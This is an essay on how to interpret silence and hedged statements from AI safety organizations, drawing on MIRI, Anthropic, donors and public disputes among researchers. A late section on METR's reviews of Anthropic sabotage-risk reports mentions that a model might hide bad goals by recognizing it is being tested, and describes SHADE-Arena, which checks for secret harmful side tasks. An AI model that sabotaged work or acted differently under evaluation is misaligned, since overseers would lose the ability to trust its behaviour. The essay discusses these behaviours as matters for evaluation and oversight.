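They might have avoided this if they had agreed to Szilard's plan before anyone had published much, because nobody notices missing papers in a field that never had any. A broad rule also helps. If an AI laboratory delays all its strategic papers by six months, as Google DeepMind reportedly does, a rival can't tell which of them matter most. But if a laboratory publishes freely for years and then suddenly stops writing about one method, rivals can guess that the method is important.

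MIRI's silence was much harder to read as a sign of discovery. MIRI had announced its policy, so the shortage of papers surprised nobody, and it had been nervous even about work with no obvious military or commercial use. In the announcement, Nate Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to check that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. An organization that worries about a theory like that will keep plenty of harmless things secret, so its secrecy doesn't show that it has found anything important.

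### How donors read MIRI's silence

Nate Soares expected the policy to put off some donors, but thought MIRI could accept this because money was less of a constraint than before. A new group with three months' salary in the bank could hardly have adopted the same policy.

Larks, a pseudonymous writer and donor who worked at a hedge fund, had compared AI safety organizations every year since 2016, roughly as a financial analyst compares companies, by reading what each had published and weighing it against its budget. In 2018 MIRI published "essentially nothing" apart from a few pieces, which made it hard to assess this way, and Larks found this very awkward.

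Larks saw a good reason for the silence, which is that some safety research probably has to be secret. Donors who fund only what they can read will tempt researchers to publish dangerous results to win grants. In Verrecchia's model, the organization bears the cost of publishing and weighs it properly. But faster progress toward dangerous AI would harm everyone, and an organization short of money may give that harm too little weight. The temptation to publish grows as donors penalize silence more heavily.

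But other explanations fitted just as well. MIRI might have produced nothing worth publishing, or its researchers might have enjoyed having exciting secrets. They might even have been doing something bad and trying not to get caught. Larks added a year later that many talented teams had spent years in isolation on something pointless. Charlatans would soon learn to say "trust me, it's very important and has to be secret" if donors gave money to anyone who said it.

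Larks considered three ways a donor might get around the problem. The donor could trust the researchers if she knew they had perfect integrity, but Larks didn't think this was true of MIRI or of many other organizations. She could hope that employees would leak wrongdoing without revealing dangerous ideas. Or a few large donors could read the secret research and vouch for it to small donors. Larks noted that if MIRI had such an arrangement, it hadn't disclosed it.

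Larks had supported MIRI for many years but gave it nothing that year, writing that donating "in good faith" was impossible given the lack of disclosure. MIRI's large budget and reserves were also reasons. Larks gave some of the money to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group whose published work had impressed Larks with its quality and quantity.

Larks had put these decisions into a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first, and had advised them not to skip to the conclusions. Probably few readers followed this advice. *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019), on Scott Alexander's blog, sent donors interested in AI to that year's comparison and told them to search the page for "conclusions" if they just wanted the favourites. Many people could therefore learn how a careful reader interpreted MIRI's silence without ever seeing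 the reasoning.

Several people thought Larks had been too strict. A researcher with MIRI funding argued that donors can treat an organization's private work as overhead, like office rent, and ask whether its public work alone is worth the whole budget. This is a sensible test for an organization that publishes a fair amount. It gives a minimum estimate of the organization's value, since the private work may be worth something too. For MIRI in 2018 that minimum was low, and a donor would have had to guess at the value of the private work.

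Another commenter doubted that the secrecy had deprived donors of much information. When MIRI published freely, most scientists ignored it, and the few outsiders who engaged with its work, such as Paul Christiano, mostly said they didn't see why it would succeed. The commenter didn't think they would have refuted the new research either, had MIRI published it.

They also disagreed about how to read MIRI's own reports. At the end of 2019, MIRI told donors that its results were disappointing. Larks gave this little weight, arguing that some organizations are more boastful than others. The commenter replied that an organization trying to fool its donors would be unlikely to admit slow progress. Larks was right that comparing the tone of two organizations' reports is a poor way to tell which is doing better. But MIRI had sounded more hopeful only a year earlier, and a fixed habit of modesty wouldn't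 explain why its tone changed. The more pessimistic reading turned out to be correct, since MIRI gave up on its main new project in 2020.

Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI improved because MIRI published work that an outside expert could read. When Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it was unimpressed by MIRI's technical work. The next year it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, and gave as a main reason an outside expert's very favourable review of the logical induction paper.

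MIRI then stopped publishing most of its results, but the grants continued. Open Philanthropy gave about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each to cover two years. This time it explained its decisions only briefly. It said that its view of the case for and against MIRI had changed little, and that a committee of people it trusted in the effective altruism community had set the amounts by combining their individual judgements. It didn't claim that the committee had inspected MIRI's private research. Its stated reason for funding MIRI had changed from a particular result to general confidence in the organization.

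That can be a reasonable way to respond to blanket silence. Daniel Dewey, who worked on technical AI grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that he gave MIRI's older line of research about a 10% chance of being very helpful. Someone who started at 10% and used the figures from the Harrow example would drop to 9.5% after blanket silence and to less than 3% after selective silence. If a grant is worth making at 10%, it is almost certainly still worth making at 9.5%. Open Philanthropy didn't publish such a calculation, and a large funder also has other ways to learn about a charity, including long conversations with its staff. Larks had some of these conversations too, and thanked MIRI for being generous with its time, but still felt unable to give.

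Losing Larks as a donor did MIRI no visible harm. By Larks's count, MIRI had about $9.4 million in cash and pledges at the end of 2019 and about $13.4 million at the end of 2020, when it ran no formal fundraiser. The donors who minded the silence most generally gave too little to change MIRI's policy by leaving.

### Silence taken as reassurance

Donors tend to ask whether silence means that a program is failing. A legislator or newspaper reader who hears nothing alarming from AI scientists may instead conclude that the scientists have matters under control, reasoning that they would surely speak up if they thought their work might kill everyone.

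In an online exchange with a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, Soares argued that alignment researchers at AI companies mostly talk in public about promising technical ideas and rarely about how frightening they find the situation. Listeners conclude, he said, that competent people are in charge and that these people don't object to the AI race. Several elected officials had also told him they noticed that the companies never asked governments to stop everyone, themselves included, and that they judged from this how worried the companies really were.

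The legislator's reasoning is sound if worried scientists usually speak up. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular researcher at an AI company fears extinction, and then hears her talk for an hour without mentioning it. If he believes that a worried researcher would mention it 80% of the time, his estimate should fall to 17%. But if her employer discourages the subject, so that only 10% of worried researchers would mention it, his estimate should fall only to 47%. If he doesn't know this and assumes 80%, he will be far more reassured by her silence than he should be.

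The DeepMind researcher thought such rules were normal. Large companies let employees talk to journalists only if they trust them not to cause embarrassing headlines, and someone who ignored this would probably lose permission to give interviews. He thought people should assume that anyone who represents a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. He admitted that some listeners wouldn't assume this and might draw false conclusions from his own interviews. He regretted that but accepted it because he thought he could do more good by influencing the company from inside.

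His advice to listeners is right, but the experiment by Jin and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they will follow it. Many receivers in that game weren't suspicious enough of silence, even though the game was simple and the senders' motives were easy to guess. Legislators have less information than those receivers did, since AI companies don't usually disclose what their press offices forbid. But they can now read Jacob Coxon's account of how differently insiders talk in private.

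The researcher also doubted that a few more voices from the companies would change much, since Geoffrey Hinton was already warning people about extinction and is far more famous than anyone on a safety team. But Hinton left Google in 2023, so listeners can assume that the people still at the companies must know something he doesn't, and only those people can correct that assumption.

Soares thought alignment researchers' silence mattered so much that governments would take notice if they all resigned together and said why. The DeepMind researcher agreed that a mass protest would have some effect, but less than Soares imagined, because many other employees work on getting AI models to follow instructions without thinking much about extinction, and they would stay. A company could then tell legislators, without obviously lying, that it still had many people working on alignment.

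## Telling withheld belief from real disagreement

A mild statement can be harder to interpret than silence. Suppose two researchers at different AI companies each tell a reporter that advanced AI "poses serious risks". One privately thinks there is a 40% chance that it will kill everyone, and chose the phrase to keep her job. The other thinks the chance is 2% and said what she meant. The reporter can't tell from the phrase which researcher is withholding her view.

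Suppose an observer knows that half the researchers in the field hold the strong belief and half hold the mild one. If those with the strong belief speak mildly 70% of the time, and those with the mild belief do so 95% of the time, a mild statement should lower the observer's probability that the speaker holds the strong belief only slightly, from 50% to 42%. The observer would learn more by asking the speaker for a number. If a researcher with the mild belief would give one 90% of the time, and a researcher hiding the strong belief would give one 30% of the time, a refusal should raise that probability from 42% to 84%.

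People who doubt each other's candour often skip this step and guess. In April 2026, two well-known writers on AI risk did so in public, and both later took back part of what they said.

### Bensinger's charge and Alexander's answer

Someone asked Rob Bensinger of MIRI what harm effective altruists had done on AI risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers, and Open Philanthropy was its largest funder. Bensinger blamed Amodei and a cluster of what he called "Open-Phil-ish people" for three habits. He said they worried only about dangers they could already see. They wouldn't worry about alignment without proof that it was impossible, yet they wouldn't hope for a treaty without proof that governments could cooperate. And they played down their concerns together to look respectable and save their influence for later.

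Only the accusation of playing down concerns is about candour. Someone could sincerely believe that speculation about future dangers is bad science, or that China will never agree to a treaty, and she would not be hiding anything even if she were badly wrong.

Scott Alexander replied that he had hardly seen effective altruists being shy about their beliefs. He said that Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, had put his p(doom) at 50% on his personal blog and had said that if everyone thought as he did, "we would probably just pause AI development". Alexander also cited Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and his wish for another five to ten years before AGI. Alexander argued that neither man had called the situation hopeless because neither thought it was.

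Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thought both posts were confused. He talks regularly with the people who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy around 2022, including Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, and he guessed that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours talking to them about this. He said they had never pressed him to play down his concerns. He distinguished them from Amodei, who he believed puts the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5%. Shlegeris considered that estimate indefensible but did not think Amodei was hiding a higher one.

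Shlegeris's account also weakens one of Alexander's examples. Amodei can consistently put the chance of disaster at 25% and the chance of AI turning on humanity below 5%, because terrorists might also misuse AI or a dictator might use it to seize permanent power. Alexander agreed afterwards that Amodei did not find an AI takeover very plausible, and thought Amodei was much more worried about something like permanent dictatorship. The 25% is therefore probably not Amodei's estimate of extinction from misaligned AI. He has spoken publicly about catastrophe, but the figure is not evidence that he shares MIRI's main fear.

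### Habryka and the search for quotations

Oliver Habryka partly sided with Bensinger. He thought the description was a bit of a caricature but reasonably accurate for Anthropic's leaders and, as far as he could guess, for the current heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He pointed out that almost nobody on Shlegeris's list still worked at Coefficient Giving. Shlegeris answered that many of Bensinger's complaints were about the period when those people did work there. So Habryka and Shlegeris disagreed partly about whom Bensinger had accused.

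They also disagreed about Cotra. Habryka remembered her saying things a few years earlier that resembled the advice to play down concerns. Shlegeris didn't remember this and asked ChatGPT to search her writing. He said the closest match was the request in her draft report that people not share it widely in a form that lost the detail. Habryka then asked ChatGPT to restate the accusation in words that someone might willingly endorse, and it became the claim that people worried about AI should present their concerns selectively and with discipline, to stay credible and attract allies. ChatGPT found strong support for this version in her work.

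Both searches covered the same writing by Cotra, but the accusation had changed between them. Nearly everyone who writes for the public is selective about presentation, so evidence of that does little to show that someone has agreed with others to sound less worried than she is. Habryka said he could look for better quotations but was only about 75% sure that any were written down. He also said he no longer had this impression of Cotra at all. Without the quotations, an outsider can only compare two people's memories, and has little reason to hold the accusation against her.

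Habryka made a better point when he called Alexander's reply an example of the pressure that Alexander said he hadn't seen. Alexander denied that people in the field were shy about their beliefs, but he also told Bensinger off for attacking allies and said MIRI should have been more strategic years ago. This is only one example, from a blogger who works for neither Anthropic nor Coefficient Giving. Habryka thought most effective altruists would have applauded the reply, while Shlegeris expected many to change their minds after reading criticism of it.

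### What Bensinger took back

Bensinger apologized to Shlegeris for sounding harsher than he meant to and for seeming to condemn everyone who had worked at Open Philanthropy. He said he already knew that many of its staff had very reasonable views. He called his wording needlessly confusing and sloppy because it mixed the present views of Amodei and a few others with much older habits across the movement. He had also worked sarcastic criticism into his summaries of other people's views, so nobody could have recognized their own position in them.

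He still thought his broader criticism was substantially right. He said people in and around Open Philanthropy had contributed to a culture of caginess, though he was unsure how to divide the blame among them, Oxford academics and MIRI. He also stood by his entire complaint about Anthropic, which he accused of an "egregious candor gap".

Alexander also withdrew his accusation that MIRI was trying to sabotage everyone else's strategies. Several of its communications staff had attacked other groups, and he took this for official policy. He apologized after Yudkowsky told him it wasn't. He and Bensinger had made much the same mistake, since each saw a few people say similar things and concluded that an organization or a movement had agreed on a plan. People who read the same essays and go to the same parties often sound alike without coordinating.

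### What "enormously important" means

Bensinger had previously misjudged how worried someone was. In 2025 the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book in a short review on X. Bensinger assumed MacAskill thought alignment was going very well and the leading companies were sensible, and wrote a long reply on that basis. The reply shocked Shlegeris, who asked Bensinger how he had interpreted MacAskill's sentence calling the risk of AI takeover "enormously important".

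Bensinger said the phrase had hardly registered with him. He had thought it might be a polite way of saying that the chance was 1 in 10,000 but still deserved attention. Shlegeris understood MacAskill to put the chance at about 5% and to think that AI companies were reckless. The phrase was consistent with both estimates, even though they differed by a factor of 500.

Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident, but thought MacAskill had been cagey and could easily have prevented the mistake. He said he would have felt far better about the review if MacAskill had added one sentence saying that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. Shlegeris replied that MacAskill was entitled to spend his review disputing the book's central claim, that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. He also asked Claude, which agreed with him that Bensinger's summary was inaccurate.

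Shlegeris is right that a reviewer who thinks the chance is 5% has no duty to the author to list everything he agrees with before explaining why it isn't 95%. But more than 100,000 people saw the review, according to the count on X, and most of them didn't know MacAskill's other views. Bensinger was probably right that many would come away thinking MacAskill was less worried than he was. MacAskill could have prevented this by giving his own estimate, without softening any of his criticism.

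### Confidence and candour

Yudkowsky has suggested that people in effective altruism speak cautiously about superintelligence because of what one can say "in polite company". Luke Muehlhauser denied that this explained his own caution. He said he had believed since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses nearly all power. By his account, he and Yudkowsky differ mainly over how confident anyone can be about a technology nobody understands yet, in circumstances nobody can foresee.

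Muehlhauser distinguished this "inside view", which he reaches from the arguments as they look to him, from his view once he also considers what usually happens with new technologies and what other thoughtful people believe. Suppose the arguments alone lead someone to 60%. She knows many well-informed people who average 10%, and gives their opinion as much weight as her own. Her considered estimate is then

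½ × 60% + ½ × 10% = 35%

She could honestly report either 60% or 35%. If she reports only the 35%, someone who heard her argue for 60% at dinner may think she lowered the number for the public. Muehlhauser avoided this by describing both views. He said his considered view was more agnostic and had not always been above "probably".

His explanation is believable, partly because he published a frightening view under his own name while working for a funder that had much to lose from looking strange. Readers can't check his account of what he believed fifteen years earlier, but they can check whether he is equally humble about claims that suit him. Someone who says the future is too uncertain to put 90% on doom should also find it too uncertain to put 90% on careful government policy working. If they hedge only the alarming claims, they may be doing it because of how the audience would react.

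### Whether Anthropic "has this covered"

Ryan Greenblatt asked a similar question about Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He agreed that AI poses massive risks and appreciated that Amodei had written about them publicly and fairly clearly. But he thought the essay strongly implied that Anthropic "has this covered", meaning that it could build very powerful AI without huge risk if it had a small lead over its rivals. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 40% overall, and at about 20% even if Anthropic were three months ahead.

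One reader didn't think the essay implied that a responsible leading company would be enough, since it calls for legislation and says Amodei is most worried about rules for society as a whole. But the reader agreed that the essay implies Anthropic's own models would be fairly safe if the company could keep up its current effort on safety, and thought this claim could easily be false. The two readers therefore disagreed less than it first seemed.

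Greenblatt called it unhealthy for a company to sound as if it has things under control if its people actually believe that the risk would be very high. He did not claim to know that Amodei believed this, and if Shlegeris is right, Amodei doesn't. In that case, the essay is a sincere account of a view that Greenblatt thinks is mistaken, and the right response is to argue against that view.

Greenblatt also expected many of Anthropic's safety staff to disagree with the essay. Evan Hubinger's admission in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence supports this guess about at least one senior employee. Jacob Coxon's claim that executives privately told him they were afraid is better evidence of withholding, because it allows a comparison between what the same people said in public and in private. But fear alone doesn't show that they thought disaster was likely,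 since a person can be afraid of a one in twenty chance that everyone will die.

Amodei's essay proposes cautious laws that would become stricter as evidence of danger grows, but a reader can't tell whether he thinks such laws are the best policy or only the best he can get. Greenblatt suggested that Amodei could remove some of this doubt by saying what a sensible government would do if it understood the situation, and separately what he would settle for given the politics.

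### The search test and the reader test

Much of the disagreement between Alexander and Bensinger came from using different tests of candour. One test is whether someone who looks for an organization's worst fear can find it in print or on a recording, and the other is whether someone who follows the organization normally would come across it.

Suppose Harrow publishes one essay about extinction in a year, and 20,000 people read it. Harrow also makes 49 other statements that year, about hiring, fraud and new software, with an average of 40,000 readers each. Harrow passes the search test, but the essay accounts for only about 1% of all readings of its statements, so a typical reader would never learn what worries Harrow most.

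Alexander's quotations show that Karnofsky and Amodei pass the search test. Bensinger accepted that an interested person could find frightening quotations from Anthropic, but he asked whether an uninformed person would learn how dangerous the situation is from its average statement, weighted by how prominent Anthropic tries to make it. He noted that Amodei gave the 25% figure on stage because an interviewer asked for it, and that Anthropic had never put a warning on its front page. He also quoted Amodei telling lawmakers that the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" made them hard to address through policy. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's belief that powerful AI may be only a year or two away.

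Amodei's essay does better on the reader test than Bensinger's description of it suggests. Its subtitle is "Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI", and it opens with a film character who wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Even someone who stops after the first paragraph learns that destruction is possible. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, told *Fortune* readers that the essay was a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings.

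Other readers took away something more reassuring. Zvi Mowshowitz linked to a summary with three million views that presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. Mowshowitz himself thought the central message was that AI might kill everyone, but that people should be careful not to take this too seriously or say it too plainly. Bensinger and Alexander relied on their own impressions and didn't count anything. A researcher could test which reading is more common by giving the essay to a few hundred people and asking what chance of extinction the writer seems to have in mind.

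Counting wouldn't settle everything, because Alexander and Bensinger also disagree about how much warning Anthropic owes. Alexander gives Amodei credit for saying frightening things that most chief executives would avoid. Bensinger thinks a company building something that could kill everyone should raise the loudest alarm it can, so Anthropic could meet Alexander's standard without meeting his.

Neither test shows what anyone privately believes. A company whose leaders sincerely put the chance of extinction at 1% will rarely mention it, so it will fail the reader test without hiding anything. A director who privately puts it at 50% can pass the search test with one remark on an obscure podcast. To show that someone is withholding a belief, a critic needs evidence of the belief itself, such as a private message, a colleague's account or an unguarded answer that differs from the prepared one.

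### Announced rules and protected surveys

An organization can save its readers some of this guesswork by publishing its rule for public statements before anyone asks. Harrow might write, "We never give odds of extinction, because newspapers quote them without the conditions they depend on. This doesn't mean our odds are low." Readers can't check whether Harrow follows the rule, but former employees can, and they can embarrass it by reporting a violation.

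An anonymous staff survey, like Conjecture's, can reveal a gap between what leaders say and what their colleagues believe. Employees may still fear that their boss will recognize their answers, especially at a small organization. A variant of a method the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 protects them even if the boss sees every form.

Suppose an outsider asks Harrow's staff whether its public statements understate the risk as they see it. Everyone secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but the total is still informative. If a fraction y of the staff answer "yes", the fraction who really think so is about

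2y − 1

If 75% answer "yes", about half the staff think Harrow understates the risk. But the coin adds a lot of noise. With 30 people, the standard error of the estimate is about 16 percentage points, so Harrow could detect a large gap but not a small one. At a company with 1,000 staff, the standard error would be about three points.

### Sealed estimates and delayed release

An organization may have a good reason not to publish an estimate now but still want to prove later what it believed. It can do this with a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but even a small change produces a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from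 a hash to the text, or to find two texts with the same hash.

Harrow's director could write, "In March 2027 we gave our program a 10% chance of success," and publish only the sentence's hash. Three years later, she could publish the sentence itself. Anyone could then calculate its hash, see that it matches the one she published earlier, and know that she hadn't changed the number since.

The director should add a long string of random characters to the sentence before calculating its hash, and keep the string secret until she reveals the estimate. Otherwise, a donor who guessed the wording could calculate the hash for each of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. If the string contains 128 random bits, someone trying a trillion strings a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

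A dishonest director could still cheat by publishing 101 hashes, one for each percentage, and later revealing whichever looks best. The method is therefore credible only if the organization publishes one hash on a fixed date each year and promises to reveal them all. Even then, a hash proves that she wrote the sentence but not that she believed it. A hash would have given Muehlhauser evidence of what he thought in 2010. It would also have helped Soares, who worried that hindsight had changed his memory of what he said about SB 1047, but it doesn't help a donor who has to decide this year.

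Delayed release works better for research results than for estimates of when AGI will arrive. If AI companies have a 30% chance of finding Harrow's result in any given year, the chance that they still haven't found it after three years is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Publishing at that point does about a third of the expected harm it would have done at the start. But if AGI may arrive within three years, Harrow's colleagues could get the result too late to use it.

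The delay in publication also needs an end date. American physicists who withheld fission papers in 1940 could expect to publish some of them after the war. MIRI set no date for publishing the research it began in 2017.

### Outside reviewers

An organization can also show an outsider what it withholds and let them report on it. In 2018, Larks wanted something like this for MIRI's secret research. Anthropic has since tried it with reports on whether its models might sabotage people's work.

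*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* announced the first of these reports in 2025 as practice for obligations Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, saw an internal Anthropic review, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* praised the arrangement because Anthropic said which of its beliefs rested on redacted evidence and METR checked that evidence.

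Anthropic repeated the exercise for its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the versions of 11 February and 3 March separately and listed the differences between its two reviews in an appendix. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes five redactions, all of which Anthropic marked with footnotes. Anthropic said it made four of them to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. For the public-safety redaction, METR thought Anthropic should also have cited the security of its operations.

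METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the public's interest outweighed Anthropic's, and whether the redactions affected any disagreement between the two organizations. It thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving the public's understanding, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

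METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it criticized much of the reasoning. It was unsure about the claim that the model very probably couldn't hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might recognize that it was being tested. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of employees, which METR didn't trust to catch dangerous new abilities. Surveying employees is a good way to find out what they believe, but they may all be wrong about the model.

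Some of the most useful information came from private correspondence, not the redacted passages. Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can secretly carry out a harmful task alongside its normal work. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR was slightly reassured about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed faults. METR published all this, so the public learned about a problem missing from Anthropic's own report.

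METR did not assess whether each thing Anthropic had said in private should have been included. This gap matters because an organization can hide far more by never writing something down than by redacting five passages. Anthropic also chose what to show METR. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, although METR's published criticisms suggest it held little back.

Review can also lead to corrections. METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report's section on the danger from models that automate AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version as its updated review anticipated. In that review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR tries to mark every conclusion that relied on nonpublic evidence, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

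These reviews covered what particular models might do, not whether Anthropic's leaders are more frightened than they sound. A reviewer could study that in a similar way, by interviewing twenty senior people in confidence, comparing their answers with the company's public statements and publishing only the size of the gap. Such a study would have been a calmer way to learn what Coxon and Hubinger said publicly in September.

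### Questions to ask

A reader who can't commission such a review can still ask a cautious organization direct questions. A refusal to answer is more informative than a mild statement, unless the organization had already announced that it never answers such questions.

| Question | Case that shows why it matters | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What probability do you give, and of what outcome? | Amodei's 25% covered more than misaligned AI, and MacAskill's "enormously important" could have meant almost anything | Whether a mild phrase reflects a mild belief |
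| Is that your own reading of the arguments, or your view after allowing for other people's? | Muehlhauser described both | Whether two different numbers from one person are both honest |
| Who in the organization believes this? | Shlegeris and Habryka were partly talking about different people, and Hubinger was blunter than Amodei's essay | Whether a cautious message hides a disagreement among the staff |
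| What would you ask governments to do if politics were no obstacle? | Greenblatt couldn't find this in Amodei's essay | Whether a modest proposal is a preference or a compromise |
| Where do you state your worst fear, and how many people see it there? | Alexander found frightening quotations, while Bensinger looked for a warning on the front page | Whether the organization passes the reader test as well as the search test |
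| Did you choose your rule for staying silent before you knew what it would hide? | MIRI announced its policy two years before its main new project failed | Whether the silence is blanket or selective |
| When will you publish what you are withholding? | MIRI set no date for its 2017 research | Whether anyone will ever be able to check |
| Who outside has seen it, and may they disagree with you in public? | METR saw Anthropic's redacted passages and published its objections | How much the reader has to take on trust |
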